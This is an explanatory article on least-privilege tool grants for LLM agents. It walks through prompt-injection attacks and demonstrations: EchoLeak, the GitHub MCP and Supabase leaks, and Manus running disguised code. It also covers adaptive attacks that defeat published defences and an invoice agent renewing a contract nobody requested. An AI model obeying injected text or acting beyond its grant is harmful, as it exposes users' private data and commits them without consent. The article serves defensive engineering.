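# Least-privilege tool access for LLM agents: choosing tools and data sources and recording their prompt-injection risk

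## What is a tool grant, and how does prompt injection exploit it?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot look up an order, read a mailbox or issue a refund. An LLM agent is a program that lets the model do such things by calling tools, which are functions that read data or take an action, such as searching orders or sending an email. The model chooses which tools to call, reads the results and continues until the task is done. Companies build agents into their products as features, each with a stated job, for instance answering support tickets or summarising the morning's mail.

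A feature's tools determine what it can do, so someone has to decide which ones it gets. The same person or team has to choose its data sources, which are any stores of text or records that the agent can read, either through a tool or because the application puts the text in the prompt. A grant is that decision together with its limits. For example, "search the signed-in user's mail, read-only" is a grant. "Mailbox access" is a much broader grant, and teams often make it when they meant the narrower one.

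Least privilege is an old rule in security engineering that a program should be granted only the authority its job requires. The rule matters more for agents than for most software because of prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent has some chance of steering it, and what the attacker gains depends on what the agent can do.

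### One tool call, step by step

For example, a mail assistant's only job might be to summarise new messages. When the user asks for a summary of this morning's mail, the application assembles a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments the tool accepts, such as a date range for a mail search.

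The model answers with a proposed call, which gives the name of a tool and values for its arguments in a format that software can parse. At this point the model has only written a request, because it has no connection to the mailbox.

The surrounding software now runs or refuses the call. The simplest build runs every call. A more careful build has a policy check, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses a proposed call. If the call goes ahead, the software sends it to the mail service with a credential. The credential might be a token that the user approved when signing in, or a company key that opens every customer's mailbox. The mail service checks the credential but has no access to the conversation that led to the call.

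Finally, the messages come back, the application adds them to the prompt as text, and the model runs again on the longer prompt. It may propose another call or write the summary. A long task repeats this cycle many times, and each result influences the next proposal.

The size of a grant depends on the credential's scopes and on how the tools are packaged. A credential usually carries scopes, which are named bundles of permitted operations, as in the OAuth authorization standard. One scope may cover reading mail and another sending it. Many tools come from outside the company that builds the feature. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which servers offer tools and data to agents. A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and one outside service, usually with several tools and a login included. A team that installs a connector for one tool often gets the others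 too.

### How an email becomes an instruction

The risk begins when a tool returns outside text, such as a stranger's email. That text joins the developer's instructions and the user's request in a single stream, and the model decides what to do next based on all of it.

Older software can prevent this kind of mixing. A programmer who builds a database query can mark a customer's input as a value, and the database will then never execute it as a command. Language models have no equally firm safeguard. Applications label which text came from the developer, the user or a tool, and model makers train their models to give those labels different weight, but this is a learned tendency that well-chosen text can overcome.

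In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker types text into the conversation to try to override the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives in content that the agent reads from an external source. The indirect form matters more for grants because it can reach the agent even when the user is honest.

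An attacker can target the mail assistant by emailing its user, which requires only the user's address. The email contains a passage written as an instruction, and the user doesn't need to open it for the attack to work. When the user next asks for a summary, the mail search fetches the email along with the rest, and the model receives the attacker's passage a few lines below the user's request. If the model treats that passage as part of its task, its next proposed calls serve the attacker. For example, it might search for password resets and then send a message that forwards them. The software runs both calls with the user's own token, as designed.

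Email is one kind of untrusted content, which is anything that someone outside the feature's trusted users and staff could have written or altered. Sotiropoulos says attackers also hide instructions in PDFs, retrieved documents and the output of other agents. In one of his examples, a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub returns output that suggests follow-up actions, and the agent carries them out as if they were part of the workflow. In another, an attacker plants text in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, and the text affects the assistant's answers weeks later. The 2026 edition of a widely used risk list extends prompt injection to attacks hidden in images and audio, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

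### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Giving a program more authority than its task needs is a mistake that long predates language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out design principles for shared computers. Under least privilege, the most widely adopted of these, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that will complete the job. The rule applies whether or not the program is honest, and it limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. Saltzer and Schroeder also define confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release that data, which is a fair description of what the owner of a mail assistant wants.

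A program can violate least privilege without anyone noticing until a third party exploits its extra permissions. The standard account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX because it kept usage statistics there, but the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

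None of the obvious fixes works well. If the compiler refuses to write outside the user's own directory, it blocks people with good reason to put their output elsewhere. If it refuses to write to SYSX, it blocks the few who may legitimately write there. If it refuses only the billing file by name, the other sensitive files remain exposed. According to Hardy, the underlying fault was that the compiler drew authority from both the user and its own licence, and nothing tied a particular write to one or the other. This is why it is called a confused deputy, a program that holds authority for one purpose and uses it for another at the request of someone who lacks it.

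This kind of authority is ambient, meaning that it takes effect because the program holds it, and the program never has to state which permission it is using or for whom. Hardy came to think that programs needed capabilities instead. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an unforgeable ticket to a named object. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the billing file, which the user did not have.

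An agent with standing credentials, which stay valid from task to task and cover more than the task at hand, is a confused deputy in this sense. The mail assistant holds the user's token, a stranger's email supplies the request, and the mail service receives a valid token. The agent is arguably in a worse position than the compiler, which received the file name in a defined slot, so its developers could know which part of the input came from the user. A model receives everything in one text, and no dependable record shows which passage led to a given call. Capabilities therefore solve only part of the problem. Software can give the agent a capability that only allows reading this morning's messages, which removes much of the danger, but the agent can still mistake a stranger's request for the user's within those limits.

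Credentials can also leak from one agent to another. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks during a handover to a second agent meant to have little authority. An attacker who can reach only the second agent can then delete a private repository or make it public.

### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked lists of software risks, calls the over-generous grant "excessive agency". *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the weakness that lets unexpected or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whether the cause is a hallucination, a prompt injection or something else. The entry gives three root causes.

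Excessive functionality means the agent has tools, or functions within tools, that the job does not need. For example, a developer who wants the agent to read documents might pick a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them. A team might also try out a tool during development, replace it and never remove the first one. Open-ended tools are another example, such as a tool that runs any shell command when the agent only has to write a file.

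A tool has excessive permissions when its credential allows more than the tool needs. A tool that only reads from a database may connect under an identity that can also insert, update and delete records. A tool that serves one user may log in with an account that can open every user's files. The list of tools that the model receives may not show this extra access.

The remaining cause is excessive autonomy, which means an agent can take a consequential step without an independent check. For example, it can delete a user's documents without anyone having to confirm.

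OWASP applies all three to a mail-summarising assistant much like the one above, with a remedy for each: choose a tool that contains only mail-reading functions, sign in with a read-only OAuth scope, or make the user review each draft and press "send". The first remedy fails if an update to the connector adds a sending function. The read-only scope is more reliable because the mail service will still reject any attempt to send. Manual review depends on the user noticing something wrong, possibly after reading dozens of drafts that day. The first two remedies take away nothing that a summarising feature needs, but they don't suit a feature that answers mail, because it has to be able to send.

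OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the project had already discussed excessive agency but felt it had to go deeper. The list's ten entries, which do not include excessive agency, are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

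Much of the old entry survives under these headings, but some of the new material applies directly to grants. Under tool misuse, Sotiropoulos describes sequences in which every call is within policy but the combination causes harm: an agent deletes records it is allowed to delete, then emails a report it is allowed to email, and the data has left the company. A review that approves tools one at a time will miss this. The supply-chain entry covers tools that an agent loads while it runs, including MCP servers, so what the agent calls may differ from what the team approved. The entry on human trust identifies a weakness in the third remedy above, because a manipulated agent can also argue persuasively for approval. The list pairs least privilege with "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting only the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded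 task requires.

OWASP's separate list for LLM applications still uses the older term, excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the list's August 2026 edition moved excessive agency from sixth place to third and kept the same three causes. The two lists overlap somewhat. Help Net Security quotes the project leads as assigning a model with tools, memory and downstream consequences to the agentic list, yet excessive agency, which is almost entirely about such models, remains on the LLM list. A team choosing tools should read both lists but should not rely heavily on the rankings, since practitioners' votes made up 75% of the weight and data from 6,639 recorded incidents the other 25%.

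### Preventing an injection and limiting what it can do

Developers can make the mail assistant safer in two ways. They can make the model less likely to follow the stranger's instruction, through training, filters for suspicious passages, or clearer labels on outside text. They can also accept that the model will sometimes follow it and limit the damage, by removing the sending tool, narrowing the token, or putting a policy check in front of each call.

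OWASP now favours limiting what a system can do over trying to make its model impossible to fool. The leads of its 2026 list advise developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", as quoted by Help Net Security. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, asks for enforceable controls on what these systems can "access, decide and do". This advice rests more on expert judgement than on recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine notes that prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting it hard and few clean exploits reaching the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare.

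The better argument for limiting permissions is that prevention stops only some injections, and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a defence stops 99 of every 100 injected emails and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 emails works is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and real rates vary widely between models and defences, but an attacker can easily send another email. By contrast, if the agent's token lacks permission to send mail, every attempt to send mail with it fails, however many times the attacker tries.

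Restricting an assistant's tools makes it less useful and cannot stop every attack. An assistant that cannot send mail cannot reply to messages. One that can reply has access to private messages, text from strangers and a way to communicate externally in a single session. Under Meta's Rule of Two, developers should not leave an agent with that combination unsupervised. Even a read-only assistant must give the user a summary, and an attacker could make it omit a fraud warning or give the wrong account number for an invoice. Tighter permissions cannot prevent this because the assistant's job is to write the summary, so the user depends on the model not being fooled.

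## How often do injected instructions work, and what damage have they done?

The argument for limiting an agent's permissions depends on the assumption that the model will follow some injected instructions. Researchers have tested that assumption by attacking published defences, and model developers now measure how often injections succeed against their own products. There is less evidence about real attackers, and most of the best-known cases are demonstrations by security researchers.

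### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed list of known attacks. A low success rate on that list shows little about an attacker who studies the defence and writes something new. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues therefore attacked twelve published defences, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to beat it. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

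In each round of an automated attack, software proposes several versions of the malicious text, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each came to the attacker's goal and uses the best to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites the best candidates, while the reinforcement-learning version also uses the scores to train the model that writes the attacks. The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

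Some of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting adds special markers to indicate which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on task. The team tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work with tools. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, and the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. A common trick was to present the attacker's task as a required step in the user's own task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

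Training the model on examples of attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign, one such defence, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack raised it to 96%. Another approach uses a second model to filter out suspicious text before it reaches the agent. The search attack got past three such filters more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Much of the text that got through read like routine office messages, such as a note about a new company policy on rescheduling meetings.

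MELON, a cleverer defence, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise instead of the user's request. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the outside text, so MELON flags it. The search attack still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON works. An attacker who did know could write text that triggered no malicious tool call whenever the task was a summary, which raised the success rate to 95%.

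These percentages do not predict how often a single malicious email will work. The attackers had large computing budgets and, against the filters, saw a confidence score after each try, whereas someone attacking a commercial mail assistant usually gets much less feedback. Nasr and colleagues studied whether anyone could break each defence, but not how few resources an attack would need. They also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the tests differed. Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

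The human results are harder to discount because people broke every defence in the competition, even with limited feedback. On a subset of scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, and the search attack succeeded in 69%. A team therefore learns fairly little when an automated attack tool finds no successful attack on its feature.

All twelve defences rely on a model, either the agent's own or a second one, to resist or recognise malicious text. None of them removes any of the agent's permissions, so the results are not evidence against limiting its tools. Researchers have also tested tool limits on AgentDojo.

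### What developers report about current models

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents released with new models. VentureBeat has covered Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card for Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6. The security firm Gray Swan supplies a benchmark that Anthropic uses and also keeps a public tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the tracker's latest results.

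| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, safeguards off | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
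| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards off | Rate per attempt | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards on | Rate per attempt | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Average rate | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
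| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | UA.News |

Rates have fallen since then for at least one developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

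The setting can matter more than the model. In the restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded more than one time in six. The weakness persists in newer models. Most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on Gray Swan's benchmark is in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Haiku 5.5 is also less resistant on that benchmark than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. A team that moves a feature to a cheaper model should therefore expect its rate of successful injections to change, possibly by a lot. The weakest model on Gray Swan's tracker, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, has a 94.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks.

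Safeguards are extra checks that the developer runs around the model. They cut the browser rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, but some work much better than others. On its page about browser defences, Anthropic reports that an earlier set reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set brought them down to 1.4%. A company that builds its own agent on one of these models needs to find out which safeguards come with the model, because if there are none, the rate without safeguards is the relevant one.

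Comparing developers is difficult because they test different things. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only connector attacks that OpenAI already knew about. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red, whose direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, compared with 3.77% for indirect ones. TechRepublic adds that these rates measure how often attempts succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a live product.

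### From one attempt to many

Even at a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, an attacker who keeps trying is likely to succeed eventually. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. This formula, also used in the earlier example of 100 emails, gives about 3% after 15 attempts and about 86% after 1,000 for *p* = 0.2%. Attempts are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the next one's chance of success.

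Published results show that this assumption is wrong, at least for these tests. The table below compares the formula's prediction with the measured rate. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and setting | Success at 1 attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
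|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest when the attacker has many attempts. This is probably because the chance of success varies widely between situations. Suppose an agent does ten jobs. Injections can't disrupt nine of them, but each attempt on the tenth has a 20% chance of success. The average rate is 2%, so the formula predicts an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a job picked at random. The true chance is about 10%, because only one job in ten is vulnerable.

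This lowers the average risk, but an attacker with 100 attempts is still practically certain to succeed against the tenth job. A team cannot tell from a published average which kind of job its feature does. Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure improves, as the adaptive attacks did.

If the average success rate is 0.2% and an attacker sends 100,000 injected emails to users of a popular assistant, the expected number of successes is 200, whether or not the attempts are independent. Benchmarks use strong attacks, so crude emails would probably succeed less often. But sending them costs little, and a few successes may be enough for the attacker if each one gives access to a mailbox.

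### What attackers are trying on the web

Attack rates don't measure how many people are attacking. In April 2026 Google published a study of injections on public web pages, based on Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Software first searched for known injection phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then judged the intent of each passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. This filtering was necessary because most initial matches came from harmless material, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection.

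Most of the remaining cases were mild. Some pages contained prank instructions to change an AI assistant's tone, or instructions to add useful context to a summary. Others contained text meant to make assistants recommend a particular business, and some of that text appeared to come from automated marketing software. A few site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, including one who tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading.

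In the malicious group, Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it gave was apparently a site owner's experiment. Other pages contained commands to delete every file on the reader's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google did not find significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't report the underlying counts, so the rise could represent a modest number of pages. The figure measures attempts, and the study doesn't show how many of them fooled an agent.

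The method probably undercounts skilled attackers because it searches for familiar phrases, and many of the injections that worked for Nasr and colleagues contained no obvious attempt to override the user. The archive also contains no private email, support tickets or content behind a login, and it leaves out most social media. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacking them cheaper.

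Other reports confirm that real attackers are experimenting with injected instructions. In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its own platform with hidden instructions meant to manipulate its detection systems (*Adversarial deception*, 2026). This kind of attack aims to cause a wrong verdict, so it can work even on a model that can do nothing but label a script as safe. By August, criminals were developing tools to target AI agents, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

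### Four demonstrations and the grants behind them

Security researchers staged all four cases below. The cases show what an attacker could have done with the permissions real products had at the time, not actual thefts from customers.

EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed by the security firm Aim in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. The untrusted content was an email from outside the company. When an employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email together with confidential internal material. The injected text made the model put confidential details in an image's web address, and the employee's software sent them out when it automatically requested the image. Blocking automatic image loading would have closed this route. The permission to load images is easy to overlook because it belongs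 to the display and does not appear in any list of tools. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through GitHub's MCP server. Anyone can post an issue (a bug report or request) on a public code repository. The researchers posted one containing instructions, and a user then asked an agent to look through the open issues. The agent's token also covered the user's private repositories, so the agent could read private information and copy it into a proposed code change on the public repository, where anyone could see it. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak and still let the agent do what the user asked.

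The Supabase case, which the firm General Analysis published in July 2025, began with a customer's message to a support desk. Supabase hosts databases, and its MCP server lets a coding assistant query them. When a developer asked the assistant to show recent support tickets, instructions injected in the customer's message directed it to a table of secret access tokens. The assistant could read the table because its credential bypassed the database's rules on who may see which rows. It then wrote the tokens into the support conversation, where the attacker could read them. Read-only access would have blocked that last step, but the assistant could still have read the tokens and leaked them through another channel if it had one.

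According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at Salt Labs demonstrated an attack in 2026 on Manus, an agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. They first emailed it plain malicious instructions, which Manus recognised and reported to the user. When they disguised the instructions, Manus decoded them, ran them as code on its server, and warned the user only afterwards. The test code was harmless, so the researchers took no data and needed no channel for sending it out. The attack would have failed if Manus had been unable to run code in sessions that read strangers' email. A patch has since fixed this vulnerability.

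In each case, the agent could have completed the user's request without the permission that the attacker exploited. Showing support tickets does not require writing to them, and summarising an email does not require running a program. The GitHub and Supabase cases also depended on the combination of outside text, private data and a way to send that data out, which the Rule of Two addresses.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's browser agent, in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Such attacks could expose sensitive accounts. A 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, cited by TechRadar, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

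### The case that the danger is shrinking

A sceptic could reasonably argue that security teams are preparing for the weaknesses of older models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which came out about two months later. In tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, attackers failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The web attacks that Google found were mostly crude, and recorded incidents alone would not have put prompt injection in OWASP's top ten. If the trend continues, heavy restrictions could harm users more by making agents less useful than they help by preventing attacks.

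The likelihood that an attack succeeds depends on the model, and a risk assessment based on 2025 demonstrations may overstate it. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% per scenario at the 95% confidence level. That calculation also treats the scenarios as a random sample of the situations an agent will meet, and attackers do not choose at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about the company's own alignment tests, cautioning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

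Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and The Decoder notes OpenAI's admission that it may never be fully solved. The shortage of known attacks is also weak evidence that a new feature is safe, because attackers had little reason to target agents that could do almost nothing, and they have more reason with each added permission.

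How far a team can rely on a low attack success rate therefore depends on how much damage one success could do. A team might sensibly rely on a resistant model where the worst outcome is a misleading summary of a newsletter. If a single success could expose every customer's records, even the best rates in these tests are too high to rely on the model's resistance alone. Even when nobody attacks, tight grants limit the damage agents do by mistake. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* relays security vendor NordLayer's account of a coding assistant that needed one access token but sent a whole file of production passwords to an external AI service in ten separate sessions.

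## Which tools and data sources does a feature need?

The safest way to choose a feature's tools is to start with none and add only those its job requires, so that the team has to give a reason for each permission it adds. Teams often start instead with whatever a connector or toolkit provides, and the defaults can be very broad. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a starter toolkit for launching agents on Amazon Web Services (AWS) automatically created roles with privileges across the customer's whole AWS account, not just the resources that a particular agent used. A team that starts from such a default has to notice each excess permission before it can remove it.

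### A procedure that starts with no tools

1. State the feature's job in one sentence.
2. List the operations that the job requires, such as looking up the status of an order.
3. Match each operation to the narrowest available tool that can perform it.
4. Strike every tool that no operation needs.
5. For each remaining tool, ask whether ordinary code could fetch the data or perform the step without the model choosing it.
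6. Write down what the feature loses without each struck tool.

The third and fourth steps follow OWASP's advice on excessive agency. The rest of the procedure is a matter of judgement.

The job sentence matters because permissions alone cannot show whether an action belongs to the job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that tries to renew an expiring document-signing subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the contract is a new legal commitment that nobody asked it to make. Writing the job sentence as "pay invoices that match an approved purchase order" rather than "handle invoices" excludes the renewal.

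The fifth step reduces the number of choices an attacker can influence. If the application already knows which customer is asking, ordinary code can load that customer's account, and no injected text can make it load a different one. But the loaded text still reaches the model, so an instruction hidden in it can affect what the model does next.

Removing a tool from the list the model sees is not enough if the surrounding software would still run a call to it. In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance recommending that agents' tool calls be refused unless a rule explicitly allows them. They consider this "default-deny" rule the most critical design pattern for securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*.

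### An online shop's support assistant

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant that drafts replies to customers' questions about their own orders, for support staff to check and send. The assistant needs to do four things: read the customer's ticket, find the shop's policy, look up the order and save a draft. The shop's engineers have nine tools they could give it.

| Candidate | Possible use | Decision | What the feature loses without it |
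|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Read the customer's question and earlier messages | Keep | It cannot see what the customer asked |
| search_help_pages | Find the rules on returns or delivery | Keep | It has to guess the shop's policy |
| get_order | Check an order's contents and status | Keep | It can give only general answers |
| draft_reply | Save a reply for staff to check | Keep | Staff have to write every reply |
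| search_all_customers | Find a customer who wrote from an unfamiliar address | Strike | Staff match these tickets to accounts by hand |
| run_sql | Answer unusual questions from the shop's database | Strike | Unusual questions go to staff |
| send_email | Reply without waiting for staff | Strike | Customers get no replies overnight |
| issue_refund | Settle a complaint immediately | Strike | Staff issue refunds in the existing system |
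| fetch_url | Read a courier's tracking page | Strike | It cannot see tracking details missing from the order |

Two of the four remaining tools need the model to make a choice. A customer may ask about "sending back" a jacket when the help page is titled "Returns", so the model has to choose the search terms. If the customer leaves out the order number, ordinary code can list the recent orders on the account that sent the ticket, and the model can use get_order to open the one that seems to match. Listing those orders also removes most of the need for search_all_customers.

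The case for read_ticket and draft_reply is weaker. The application knows which ticket the staff member has open, so it could put the text in the prompt and save the model's final answer as the draft. The shop keeps read_ticket because some threads are long and the model only occasionally needs older messages. It keeps draft_reply so that the model can mark which text is for the customer and which is a comment for staff. Neither tool should let the model choose a different ticket. With that limit, the tools add little risk, but using ordinary code for both steps would also be a good design.

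The run_sql tool, which runs SQL database queries, could do everything get_order does, but it could also read any other table its credential covers, which is how the Supabase attack reached a table of secret tokens. The fetch_url tool can bring in an attacker's text and also send data out, because an agent can put order details in the web address it requests. For parcel tracking, ordinary code can instead copy the courier's status into the order record. A team that still wants fetch_url should write a risk note before adding it.

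Two terms from OpenAI help compare the short list with the full one. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced limits in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential result the agent can bring about before another independent decision is required. With the four tools, a customer who hides instructions in a ticket can at worst put a misleading draft in front of a staff member, if the limits hold. With send_email, the agent could send a customer's details to a stranger, and with issue_refund it could pay out money.

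OpenAI discusses a similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts responses. It warns that requiring approval before sending does not remove the agent's access to sensitive records or block other ways for data to leak. For example, if the support desk's software automatically loads images in drafts, an injected image address could leak order details before anyone presses "send", as in EchoLeak. The shop should therefore display drafts as plain text.

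### Data sources are grants too

After choosing get_order, the team still has to decide what an order record may contain when it reaches the model. A data source can be both something to protect and a way in for an attacker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the email inbox as an example. For each source, a team should ask who can write to it, whose data it holds and how much of a record reaches the model.

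| Data source | Who can write to it | Whose data it holds | What should reach the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one | Mostly public information | The relevant passage, as plain text |
| Inbound email | Anyone who knows the address | The user and their correspondents | The messages the task concerns |
| Shared documents | Anyone with edit access, including outside partners | The owner, colleagues and partners | Relevant passages the user may read |
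| Internal wiki | Staff, contractors and software that imports text | The company and sometimes its customers | Relevant passages the user may read |
| Customer records | Staff and internal systems, and customers in some fields | Customers | The fields the job needs |
| Memory kept between sessions | The agent, after reading any of the other sources | Every user whose sessions added to it | Entries from the same user and job |

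Web pages and inbound email are always untrusted content. The other sources are harder to classify because outsiders' text can get into them indirectly. An internal wiki that only staff can edit can still contain outsiders' text, because staff paste customers' emails into its pages. A customer record mixes facts from the warehouse with text the customer typed, such as a delivery instruction, which can contain an injection just as easily as a ticket can. Teams should classify such records field by field. The shop's get_order could return the items, status and expected delivery date but leave out the delivery instruction.

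Storing a label with each passage lets software use the classification. An article on the programming site DZone labels each passage "curated" or "user_generated" and records its confidentiality level and the roles that may read it. Such labels are reliable only if the company controls who can add documents and change labels. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant RAG with Amazon Bedrock and Verified Permissions* derives a document's department from its folder, so it lets people upload only to their own department's folder. Only one program may write the label files, and an alert goes off if anything else changes them. These controls mainly protect confidentiality. A document with the right department label can still contain an injection that an employee copied from an outside email.

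Memory deserves particular caution because an injection stored there can outlast the email or page it came from. The attack on Gemini's memory worked this way, and one of the eleven case studies in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) is an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory. Shared memory can also spread an injection between agents. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* points out that the starter toolkit's default permissions let any agent in an account write to every other agent's memory, so an attacker who compromises an unimportant agent can influence the important ones. SecureW2 sells access-control products, but its concern follows directly from the permissions it lists.

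A cautious team would trust a memory entry no more than the least trusted text the agent had read when it wrote the entry. The shop's assistant doesn't need memory and can start afresh with each ticket. It won't remember that a customer prefers short replies, but staff can note that on the customer's account.

The more data a feature receives, the more it can leak, even without an attack. AWS's *Authorizing access to data with RAG implementations* advises companies to assume that anything in a prompt could appear in the answer. If an order record includes payment details, the assistant might put them in a draft by mistake.

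### Filtering retrieval by the user's permissions

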